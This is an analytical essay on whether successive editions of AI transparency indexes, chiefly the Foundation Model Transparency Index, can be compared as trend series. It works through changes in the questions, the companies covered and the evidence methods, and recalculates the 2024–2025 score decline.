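# Independent AI transparency indexes as long-running data series: funding, staffing, method changes and company cooperation

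## What the three indexes are and what a trend series requires

AI transparency indexes are recurring public assessments, published by universities and non-profit organizations, of what AI companies disclose about the systems they build. The publishers cannot compel companies to answer, so they rely on what companies have already made public and what companies agree to tell them. Three indexes have had more than one edition, namely the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the AI Safety Index and the AI Agent Index. An edition is one published round with its own questions, companies and closing date for evidence. Readers often compare editions and see a trend, but whether the editions are comparable depends on details of method that rarely appear in headlines.

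A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that building a foundation model takes immense amounts of data and computing, while adapting one takes far less, so a small set of companies builds the models that thousands of firms and millions of people use. As a working definition, an AI agent is a product that plans and carries out tasks through tools, such as a web browser or a company database, with limited human involvement. Casper, Bailey and colleagues noted in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, so they looked for a combination of properties, including long-term planning and the ability to act on the world with little or no human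 mediation.

An indicator is one question or criterion on which raters score a company, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Social scientists combine many indicators into an index to get a number for something they cannot measure directly, such as transparency or human development. The AI Agent Index is not quite an index in this sense because it does not combine its indicators into a score.

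Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton publish the FMTI, which is based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The team scores each company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover the resources that go into the model (data, labor, computing), the model itself and its use by customers. The team awards points for disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that publishes its data workers' wages earns the point whether the wages are good or bad.

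The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which judges companies' conduct. The first edition appeared in December 2024 (November in the institute's own list of past editions), and three more followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades from A to F.

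The AI Agent Index is a catalogue of AI agents compiled by academics at MIT, Cambridge, the Hebrew University and elsewhere. Its two editions cover the market as of December 31, 2024 and December 31, 2025. The compilers fill in a card of written notes for each agent but do not score it. The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, describes 67 systems in 33 fields each. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 systems in 45 fields each and calls itself "a revision rather than a reiteration" of the first.

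### Snapshots and trends

A single edition of an index can show what each company discloses at the time, who is ahead, and what is feasible. In the first FMTI, the best company scored only 54 out of 100, yet at least one company satisfied each of 82 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues could conclude from that edition alone that most companies could adopt many of their competitors' disclosure practices. The difficulty of the questions has a limited effect on this kind of conclusion, because every company faced the same ones.

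A reader has to compare two editions of an index to find out whether companies disclose more than they did a year ago, or whether a new law or an embarrassing ranking changed what they publish. The difference between the two results reflects any change in method as well as any change in the companies. A trend series is a set of results from several editions that can be compared because the raters measured the same thing in the same way. A series break is a change of method that rules out direct comparison.

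The makers of these indexes want trends as well as snapshots. Bommasani and colleagues aimed in 2023 to "determine the status quo and track how it evolves over time", and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) held in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that an index's value depends on repeated editions. But a snapshot is easily mistaken for a trend. The website of MIT's *The AI Agent Index* lists rising autonomy levels among its key findings. An autonomy level is a rating from L1, where the user directs the agent, to L5, where the user only observes. None of the 33 fields in the 2024 edition recorded autonomy levels, so the finding can hardly come from comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions. At best it comes from comparing older and newer agents within the 2025 catalogue, which leaves out any older agent that was off the market by the end of 2025.

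The spacing between editions also matters. Stanford University (2025) describes the FMTI as an annual report, but the second edition came seven months after the first, and the third came nineteen months after the second. If a chart spaces the editions evenly, the same slope represents a slower rate of change between the second and third editions than between the first and second.

### Four conditions for comparing two editions

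The questions, the companies, the way raters gather evidence, and the strictness of the scorers must stay fixed between editions, or the analyst must correct for any changes. For example, an imaginary index has ten yes-or-no questions and covers two companies, Alder and Birch. In year one, Alder earns 6 points and Birch earns 4, so the average is 5.

Suppose the raters retire three questions that both companies passed, reasonably judging that easy points are uninformative, and add three on newer topics about which neither company has published anything. Neither company changes anything, but Alder drops to 3, Birch drops to 1, and the average falls from 5 to 2. The remedy is to score both years on the seven questions they share, which gives Alder 3 and Birch 1 each time. This is called linking, which means joining editions that used different questions through the questions or companies they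 have in common. It works well when seven of ten questions are shared and much less well when few are. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators among the 100 in the 2025 FMTI, and 9 carried over unchanged. The rest were reworked, split or merged versions of old ones. The same condition applies to weights, because when each indicator is worth one point, any topic that gains indicators also gains influence over the total.

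An average can also change when the questions stay the same but the list of companies changes. If the year-one edition had covered only Alder, the average would have been 6. Adding Birch, with its 4 points, in year two would lower the average to 5, even though both companies publish exactly what they published before. The usual correction is to use a constant sample, which includes only the companies (or indicators) that appear in every edition being compared. For the FMTI, that leaves six companies across the three editions, out of the 13 in the latest one, and six long-standing participants may not resemble the industry. The same effect appears in the agent catalogue. When the compilers asked developers for corrections, 36% responded in the first edition and 23% in the second. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to their narrower selection rules, which excluded academic research groups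 that had been quick to reply. If they are right, the drop is weak evidence that companies became less cooperative.

Evidence is the condition readers most easily overlook, because it can change while the questionnaire stays the same. In year one, the raters of the imaginary index search the web themselves. In year two, they also send each company a form. Alder points them to two documents they had missed, and its score rises from 6 to 8. Birch writes down three facts it had never published, and its score rises from 4 to 7. The average rises from 5 to 7.5. Birch's three extra points reflect new disclosure prompted by the form, while Alder's two correct the raters' earlier oversight. An analyst who wants to measure only unprompted disclosure can remove Birch's new answers, which lowers the year-two average to 6. That is still one point too high to compare with year one, unless the analyst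 also credits Alder for the two documents in year one.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept all 100 indicators and the scoring thresholds from the first edition so that the results could be compared directly. But it replaced the researchers' own web search with reports in which each developer answered the indicators itself. Developers used those reports to release information that had not been public, on 16.6 indicators on average. In the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public sources.

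Scores can also change because the scorers change. Even if the ten questions and the companies' documents stay the same, new scorers might require a figure where their predecessors accepted a paragraph. Alder might then fall from 6 to 5 and Birch from 4 to 2, lowering the average from 5 to 3.5. To detect this, the new scorers can mark last year's documents as well. If they give Alder 5 and Birch 2 there too, stricter scoring explains the whole fall. Two FMTI researchers score every answer independently, and they agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. This is good evidence that colleagues in a given year read the rules alike, but it can't show whether both had become stricter since the year before. The risk is greater with an expert panel like the Future of Life Institute's, because the institute lets reviewers choose their own weights and keeps individual grades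 confidential.

For the average score, the whole problem fits on one line:

observed change = real change + effect of new questions + effect of new companies + effect of new evidence + effect of new strictness

The sum is a simplification, because the effects interact (a new question may lower a new company's score more than an old company's). The reader has one number on the left and five unknowns on the right. Only overlap between editions can separate the unknowns, through questions and companies that stayed and old documents that new scorers have marked again. The unknowns can also cancel out. If Alder and Birch had each begun to answer three more of the old questions in the year when the raters replaced three easy ones, their scores would have stayed the same despite a real improvement.

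An index can still change its questions. Those written in 2023 do not cover synthetic training data or the protocols that agents use, and Bommasani and colleagues said in the first edition that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. They later pointed to the United Nations' Human Development Index, whose compilers revised it several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and which remains among the most trusted indexes of its kind. A change in method does little harm if readers know when it happened and have some way to compare results from before and after it.

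### Who relies on the trends

Many readers do not know that the FMTI's questions changed between 2024 and 2025, when its average score fell from 58 to just under 41. The original announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, mentioned the change of criteria when it gave the figures. Four months later, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), written for the same institute, reported a drop from 58 to 40 without mentioning the new indicators. A United Nations University page describes transparency as "backsliding" after "improving for two straight years", but there had been only two earlier editions, and so only one improvement, over seven months. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article for organizations that buy AI products, presented the same two numbers as a decline in disclosure.

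People want to use these indexes as trend series partly because other long-running data is scarce, which makes even three editions seem like a lot. Standardized data for tracking progress over time does not exist for fairness, privacy or explainability, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index report.

Legislators have the most at stake. Wan and colleagues count the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress among the policy efforts that took up the first FMTI, and the 2024 edition advised policymakers to consider stepping in where transparency had not improved. That advice is sensible if the comparison between editions is sound. A false rise in scores would persuade a legislature to leave a subject to voluntary disclosure, and a false fall could lead it to act against companies that had not withdrawn any information.

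Investors and corporate customers run a similar risk when they judge a single company. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, partly because the questionnaire changed, so a fund would be wrong to conclude from the score that Meta had withdrawn half of what it used to publish. Some withdrawals were real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. A journalist who doesn't separate the two causes of falling scores misses the better story, that a company stopped disclosing what it used to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues expected the index to strengthen employees who argue for openness, but those employees are in a poor position if they win more disclosure and their company's score falls anyway.

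Researchers want to use the scores to find out what makes companies more transparent, which is hard even with clean data. One scholar reviewed a ranking organization's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups to establish that an earlier ranking of technology companies on free expression and privacy had influenced those companies. A break in the series makes this harder. Between the second and third FMTI editions, California enacted a transparency law for advanced AI and the Stanford team rewrote most of the index's questions. Anyone who compares the two editions' average scores to measure the law's effect will also count the effect of the new questions.

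## Yes-or-no scoring: three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In every edition of the FMTI, the team has written the indicators, chosen the companies, gathered evidence, had two researchers score it separately, let each company respond, and settled the final score. The team changed how it gathers evidence in 2024 and rewrote the indicators in 2025, so no two of the three average scores come from exactly the same procedure.

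### From indicator to final score

For the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues drew the indicators from research on AI transparency and sorted them into three domains: 32 "upstream" indicators on the resources used to build a model, 33 on the model itself and 35 "downstream" indicators on its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition and notes on what earns the point. Companies must state the information explicitly. For example, a company earns the point for hardware ownership only if it names the organization that owns the machines, even when the answer seems obvious.

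In yes-or-no scoring, the scorer applies a single threshold to a narrow question, which leaves less room for personal judgment. But a point doesn't show how much the company disclosed. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google ones. For its next model it reported only about 1,500 processors in a rough 60:40 split, and its score did not change. Meta had once disclosed 16,000 Nvidia chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, and it lost the point. Wan and colleagues describe both companies' later disclosures as less informative than their earlier ones.

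In 2023 the team chose ten companies for their influence, their variety and the likelihood that they would stay in business long enough to be followed over time, and it did not require their consent. In 2024 it wrote to 19 companies and scored the 14 that agreed to take part, so willingness to cooperate helped determine the sample. In 2025 it wrote to 23 companies, and seven agreed. It scored six others anyway because it considered them too important to leave out.

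The researchers picked each company's flagship model in 2023. In 2024 they let the companies choose, and advised them to weigh resources spent, capabilities and effect on society. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that a company could nominate its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that outsiders could not check whether it had. In 2025 the companies that took part chose their models in consultation with the researchers.

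For the 2023 edition, researchers followed a written protocol to search for information each company had published by September 15 of that year. Two of them then scored each company on every indicator, each recording a 0 or 1, the source and a written justification. When their scores differed, they discussed them until they agreed.

Companies could then respond to their scores. In 2023 they had two weeks and could cite only information that was already public at the cutoff. Eight of the ten companies contested scores, 8.75 each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points as a few errors were corrected. In 2025 this step supplied a sizable share of the points. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Wan and colleagues attribute a few of these changes to the team's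 effort to apply its criteria evenly across companies, but most came from the companies.

### What scorer agreement measures

The two scorers agreed on about 85% of cells in the first two editions and 89% in the third, but some of that agreement is luck. If two people each awarded the point at random in 37% of cells, they would still agree 53% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

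kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bommasani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which counts as substantial by a common convention. If both scorers awarded points equally often, the same formula gives about 0.70 for 2024 and between 0.75 and 0.78 for 2025. The improvement in 2025 therefore remains after correcting for chance agreement.

The agreement between scorers has more than one possible cause. The 2025 indicators are more specific, and for the first time companies received an example of a satisfactory answer to each, which made their reports more uniform. But scorers also agree easily when a company has disclosed nothing, and the 2025 edition had many such cases. For example, Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 upstream points.

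It is more surprising that the rate of disagreement between scorers stayed the same from 2023 to 2024. The team had expected scoring to be less subjective when companies answered directly than when scorers had to search scattered web pages. It had found that the 2023 disagreements arose either because one scorer overlooked a document or because the two read an indicator differently. Company reports should have removed most of the first kind. Perhaps most of the disagreements had been about interpretation, or perhaps the companies' answers led to new ones.

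Both scorers may become stricter from one edition of this index to the next, and their agreement within an edition would not show it. In 2023 the scorers described themselves as lenient and usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. The 2024 paper kept that standard but warned that later editions might round down.

The agreement rates also apply to first-draft scores. In 2025 the scorers disagreed on 10.6 cells per company. Company responses then raised the average score by almost as many points, so the reliability of the published scores depends only partly on agreement between researchers.

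### The headline averages

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Scorer agreement | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 85.2% | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 85.3% | 57.93 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), researchers (6) | 89.4% | 40.69 | 14 and 95 |

With so few companies, one score can noticeably shift the average. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in the index's history, and without it that year's average would be 36.2. The median score fell from 57 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. The standard deviation was about 14 points in each of the first two editions and works out to about 24 in the third. The 2025 average therefore describes a typical company less well than the earlier averages did.

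The 2025 paper reports some individual scores inconsistently, so a data series compiled from its text could contain errors. One passage gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, while elsewhere they have 46 and 31. Only the second pair is consistent with an average of 40.69. The abstract gives that average as 40 rather than rounding it to 41, which explains why both figures are cited.

The four companies new to the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored below the average, and the fall in the average score from 2024 is much smaller among the companies that appear in both editions. The change of companies between the first two editions affected the average far less, because the six newcomers in 2024 averaged 57.5, within a point of the eight returning companies.

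### The objection that the index distorts transparency

On October 26, 2023, within a month of the first edition's release, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed critique on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers, they wrote, call a project transparent when it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures so that others can check the work. They estimated that a project that prioritized those releases could score as low as 30.

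The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from BigScience, an open research collaboration that the company Hugging Face started and led. The index team had scored it as Hugging Face's flagship model and given it 53 points. It lost some points on questions that hardly apply to a free research model, such as how users can appeal a suspension. Hugging Face does not run BLOOM-Z as a commercial service and cannot know how many people it affects or in which industries. The critics counted more than ten such questions.

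They also found errors. The researchers had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to build it, although the model's documentation linked to a scientific paper that gave the answer. The critics' corrected score was 85. They disclosed that they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is not independent. But readers can check the linked paper themselves, and such errors are a weakness of a method that depends on outsiders searching the web.

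The index's authors answered in correspondence, and the revised critique on EleutherAI's blog includes parts of their replies. One exchange was about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Once a developer releases them, anyone can download and run the model. The authors replied that releasing weights earns points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points, although OpenAI keeps its weights private. Releasing the weights was therefore worth one point out of 100, and access to the training data was worth two more.

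The second exchange was about user data. The authors said they would award points to a developer that disclosed it did not store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in writing every practice someone might ask about. The rule that disclosure must be explicit lets anyone re-score a company without guessing what it meant, but it favors organizations with staff to write such statements.

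The critics also had to correct an earlier version, which Lambert (2023) posted under the same title in the newsletter *Interconnects*. In it, they put BLOOM-Z at 87 and wrote that the index did not reward open weights at all. In the revised version, they put it at 85 and say they regret overlooking the point that models earn for open weights. Lambert also wrote in the newsletter that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, had privately acknowledged that the method had flaws and that the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them.

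Whether the critics' central charge holds depends largely on what the index is for. Bommasani and colleagues set out to assess companies, and questions about appeals and user data make sense for nearly all the companies they chose, though less so for Hugging Face. Open developers also did not fare worse overall. The three with open weights earned an average of 53% of the upstream points, against 9% for the other seven developers. The critics conceded that open models scored higher, and took this as a sign of how wide the real gap must be. Their objection to how points are allotted is stronger, because every indicator counts the same and releasing a whole model earns no more than posting terms of service.

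They also asked for error bars based on the scorers' disagreements, and complained that the team had not revealed how much scores changed after companies responded. The 2023 paper does report the average change, 1.25 points, but the team never added error bars. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a journal after open peer review, sixteen months after the team released the scores. The same journal published the 2025 edition (Wan and colleagues) in 2026. Peer reviewers can test the reasoning behind an index, but they would not normally rescore a thousand cells.

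### 2024: companies write the reports

Bommasani and colleagues replaced their own search with company reports partly because they expected companies to miss less of their own documentation than outside searchers had. The critics had found that the earlier search missed documentation for BLOOM-Z. The team also expected direct answers to be easier to score, and wanted to avoid the work of searching and give companies an occasion to publish more.

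The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it did not earn a point, so it raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so new disclosure made during the process accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise from 37. The rest could reflect documents that companies had published since the first edition, or older ones that the 2023 search had missed.

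Three companies allow a cleaner comparison, because the team scored the same model both times, using the same questions and thresholds. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 for Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 for GPT-4. AI21 Labs had published much more documentation, including its first model card (a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs), and roughly half of its 75 points came from information it had never published before. The improvement was real, because the public learned more about Jurassic-2, but it resulted from a request by researchers and is weak evidence of what AI21 Labs would have published unprompted.

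The new information varied in value. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, reported how many chips it had used and for how long, as well as its electricity use (812 megawatt-hours) and carbon emissions (207 tons). Scores on data labor, the work of people who write or label training material, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of that increase came from companies stating that they employed no outside workers for this work. Among the 11 developers that made no such statement, the score was 36%. Such a statement is informative if true, but it takes only a sentence to write, which lends some support to the critics' warning that companies could collect points by adding text.

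The change could also lower a company's score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found a qualifying passage in documents that the company itself did not think sufficient. From 2024 they accepted a blank answer and scored it 0. In a footnote on the method, they question whether information is really public if a systematic, laborious search fails to find it.

The 2025 average combines both kinds of evidence, and reports by companies scored about twice as high as those the team compiled.

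### 2025: new questions

Wan and colleagues kept 9 indicators, derived 36 from old ones and added 55. That gives 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators, 100 in all.

The team rewrote the indicators partly because some old ones had rewarded useless disclosures. The 2023 indicator on capabilities accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a company could earn credit for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimized for during post-training, when it refines a model after the initial training on bulk data. The team also tightened its standard for evaluations that outsiders can reproduce, which had been unclear in earlier editions, and now requires companies to release the code and the prompts.

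Other revisions made points easier to earn. Earlier editions asked about every data source, and companies mostly provided no information, so the new indicators cover only the five largest of each type. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. It can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure, and usually also by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

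The new indicators cover newer technology such as synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). They also cover more information about the companies themselves, such as how a developer organizes its staff, what it plans to release next and who reviews its decisions. Wan and colleagues see this coverage of companies as the particular strength of the index.

Some revisions made the questionnaire harder and others made it easier, so the list of changes alone cannot show whether it became harder overall. It clearly became harder on some topics, including capabilities, where companies earned 89% of the points in 2024 and 40% in 2025. The four capabilities indicators in 2025 varied widely in difficulty: twelve of the 13 companies published evaluation results, seven listed the capabilities they had optimized for, two released the code and prompts, and none reported how far its training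 data overlapped with the tests. The drop does not mean that the industry retreated, since nearly every company still published the results that buyers look for.

Regrouping the questions also changed the balance between topics. The old list had separate indicators for data workers' wages, location and legal protections, each worth one point. A single indicator now covers all three, so a company that discloses only wages may go from one point to none. The old indicator on data sources became two, one on the languages in the data and one on the subject areas.

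Before using the new indicators, the team sent them to its advisory board and to outside reviewers. In the acknowledgments, the team thanks three people for that review: Nathan Lambert, the first-named writer of the 2023 critique; Stephen Casper, who led the first edition of the AI Agent Index; and Ben Brooks, who is listed in the 2023 and 2024 papers as a contact at Stability AI, one of the companies assessed. The team deserves credit for asking a prominent critic for comments, but Lambert's review does not mean he endorsed the indicators, and the paper does not record what he recommended.

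Several of the revisions meet objections from the critique, whether or not it prompted them. The critics complained that smaller developers lost points for energy figures that only their cloud provider had, and these developers can now earn the point. They objected to pairs of questions that amounted to two levels of the same answer, and the team merged some of these, including the two on outside access to training data. They were incredulous that GPT-4 earned half the points for basic facts about the model, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned none of the points for model information. But releasing the weights is still worth one point in 100.

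Wan and colleagues matched the indicators on training data to the European Union's template for the summaries that developers must now publish, and predicted that this obligation would raise scores in "the 2026 FMTI and beyond". Stanford HAI called the index annual when it announced the third edition, but a year later, in early December 2026, the project page by Bommasani and colleagues still presented the December 2025 paper as the latest. If the next edition keeps most of the 2025 questions, readers will be able to compare average scores on a largely unchanged questionnaire for the first time since May 2024.

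## How much of the 2025 fall remains when companies and questions are held constant

The average FMTI score fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, from 57.93 to 40.69. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points come from the change in the list of companies. The 6.1-point fall still combines changes in disclosure with the effect of a rewritten questionnaire.

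The averages for groups of companies below are original calculations from the published scores, unless the text credits them to a source.

### The scores

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
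| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

These figures agree with the published averages. The nine 2025 scores and those of the four newcomers (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Midjourney 14 and xAI 14) total 529, an average of 40.69 across 13 companies. The nine 2024 scores total 498. The 2024 average of 57.93 across 14 companies implies a total of 811, so the five companies missing from the 2025 edition must have scored 313 points between them. The individual scores also match outside reports. AI21 Labs gave the same 2024 scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when it announced its own result, and The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* gives the same 2023 and 2024 scores for AI21 Labs and OpenAI.

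The text of the 2025 paper by Wan and colleagues contains two small mistakes about score changes. One passage gives Meta's 23-point loss since 2023 as its loss between 2024 and 2025. The footnote on falling scores lists six companies but omits AI21 Labs, which lost nine points.

### Newcomers account for half of the fall

The four companies new to the index in 2025 averaged 21.5 points. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6. Both changes lowered the overall average, and a simple sum shows by how much:

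fall in average = fall among returning companies + (share of 2024 companies that left × their lead over returning companies) + (share of 2025 companies that were new × their shortfall)

17.2 = 6.1 + 5/14 × (62.6 − 55.3) + 4/13 × (49.2 − 21.5) = 6.1 + 2.6 + 8.5

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the headline fall, the departures for 15% and the returning companies for 35%.

Some of the best performers left the index. Asia Business Daily's *'GPT-4·Gemini Ultra' AI Transparency Ranks Low* lists StarCoder, a model from Hugging Face and ServiceNow, first in 2024. A model from the German company Aleph Alpha tied with AI21 Labs at 75, and Microsoft scored 62. In 2025 Microsoft and Adobe declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply.

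In 2024, the overall average rose 21 points, close to the 19-point rise among the eight companies present in both editions (Stanford CRFM, 2024). In 2025, the overall average fell almost three times as much as the average for returning companies.

The newcomers DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI belong in the index because they are important developers, and including them makes the average more representative of the industry. The 2024 average is less representative than the 2025 one because the team scored only companies that had agreed to write a report. If it had also scored unwilling companies, the 2024 average would probably have been lower and the 2025 fall smaller.

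Part of the newcomers' shortfall may also reflect how the team gathered evidence. Researchers compiled all four of their reports and could find only what the companies had published. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something in public, such as code, model weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5, or about three quarters as many. On the full questionnaire, the others earned less than half as many (25.0 against 54.1). The companies that did not write reports probably disclose less, but by a smaller margin than their total scores suggest. Six fairly easy indicators can't support a more exact estimate.

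### The returning companies moved in different directions

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists who prepared each 2025 report. Seven companies wrote their own in both years, and their average score fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1. Large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses at the other five, which all scored lower and whose average fell from 54.4 to 42.4.

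| Companies compared | Number | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored | 10, 14, 13 | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Scored in 2024 and 2025 | 9 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Wrote their own reports in 2024 and 2025 | 7 | – | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The same, without IBM and Writer | 5 | – | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |
| Scored in all three editions | 6 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

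Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their average score fell from 53 to 32. Nearly all of the drop came from Mistral, which lost 37 points, 15 of them for upstream resources. At least three things changed for Mistral at once: it did not write a report, the questions were new, and its flagship was now Medium 3, whose weights it keeps private, instead of the openly released Mistral 7B. Anthropic's staff still corresponded with the researchers at length, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put in more or less effort than the year before.

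Mistral is also an example of how the models scored can change even when the sample of companies stays the same. The team scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in 2024 and on o3 in 2025, and Meta on Llama 2 and then Llama 4. This is reasonable for an index of companies, since a company that documents its new flagship poorly has become less transparent about its main product. But a lower score does not mean that the old documentation has disappeared.

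With only nine companies, the average depends heavily on which ones are included. The average fall is 2.3 points without Mistral and 10.8 without IBM. Scores fell at seven of the nine companies. That count is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it is weak evidence of a general decline. If each company were equally likely to rise or fall, seven or more would move in the same direction about 18% of the time.

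The six companies present in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. They seem to have kept about 40% of their 2024 gain, but AI21 Labs accounts for most of what remains. The average for the other five rose from 38.0 in 2023 to 49.6 in 2024, then fell back to 38.4 in 2025. The switch to company-prepared reports in 2024 contributed a lot to that year's rise.

The ranking of the six companies largely reversed. Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025. The rank correlation between the two years is −0.66, where 1 means the same order and −1 a complete reversal. If the questionnaire had become harder for every company by the same amount, the order would not have changed. Either the companies changed in different ways or the new questions suited some better than others, and probably both.

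### The missing number

Holding the companies constant removes one source of error, but 91 of the 100 indicators in 2025 were new or changed. For the nine returning companies, the change in the average has two parts:

observed change = (2025 documents under new rules − 2024 documents under new rules) + (2024 documents under new rules − 2024 documents under old rules)

−6.1 = (49.2 − x) + (x − 55.3)

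The first bracket is the real change in disclosure, as the new questions measure it, and the second is the effect of changing the questions. Both depend on x, the average that the nine companies' 2024 documents would score under the 2025 rules, which Wan and colleagues do not report. If x is 55.3, the two questionnaires are equally hard and the whole fall reflects a drop in disclosure. If x is 49.2, the companies disclosed as much as before and the change in questions accounts for the whole fall. If x is 45, the companies' disclosure improved by about four points even though their average score fell by six.

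Because the team tightened some requirements and relaxed others, x could lie on either side of 55.3.

The value of x also differs between companies. Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer follows the format of the sample answers the team sent to companies. Some of IBM's 31-point gain may therefore come from writing answers that fit the form, but some comes from valuable new information. For example, IBM reported that its model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. The old questionnaire had no indicator for cost, so IBM would have earned no points for this disclosure under the 2024 rules.

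### Nine unchanged questions

The cleanest comparison uses only the nine indicators that the team carried over unchanged. The six companies present in all three editions have 54 scores on these indicators, so one changed answer moves their average by 1.9 percentage points. All nine returning companies together have 81 scores, so one changed answer moves the average by 1.2 points.

Such a small set can detect only large changes. If a company is as likely to gain a point as to lose one, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, an analyst could therefore rule out chance only if at least six of the 54 answers changed, all in the same direction. That is a shift of 11 points, slightly more than the entire fall of the six companies on the full questionnaire. The real threshold is probably higher,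 because one company decision, such as not publishing a technical report, can change several answers at once.

Scoring error is similar in size. At their initial 2025 disagreement rate, the two scorers would have disagreed on about six of these 54 cells. A slightly different reading of the rules could therefore shift the result as much as a real trend would.

Wan and colleagues use examples to compare companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators, but do not calculate an average for them. The text of their paper does not list the nine, so an analyst has to match the two questionnaires line by line. The data needed for the calculation are public. Stanford HAI's data repository has the 2024 scores on every indicator, which anyone can reuse with attribution. For 2025, the team published a report on each company that shows each score beside the company's answer. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI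 Transparency Report*, for instance, OpenAI answers the question on how it acquired training data by naming public internet material, partners, users and human trainers, and scores 0, so a reader can see that the company did answer and the scorers found the answer insufficient.

### What companies stopped disclosing

Readers can also compare the documents directly, without using the scores. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of the computers behind its flagship model. In 2025 it named no provider, although this was the most common disclosure about computing, made by nine of the 13 companies. AI21 Labs reported training its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) but gave no figure for the later one.

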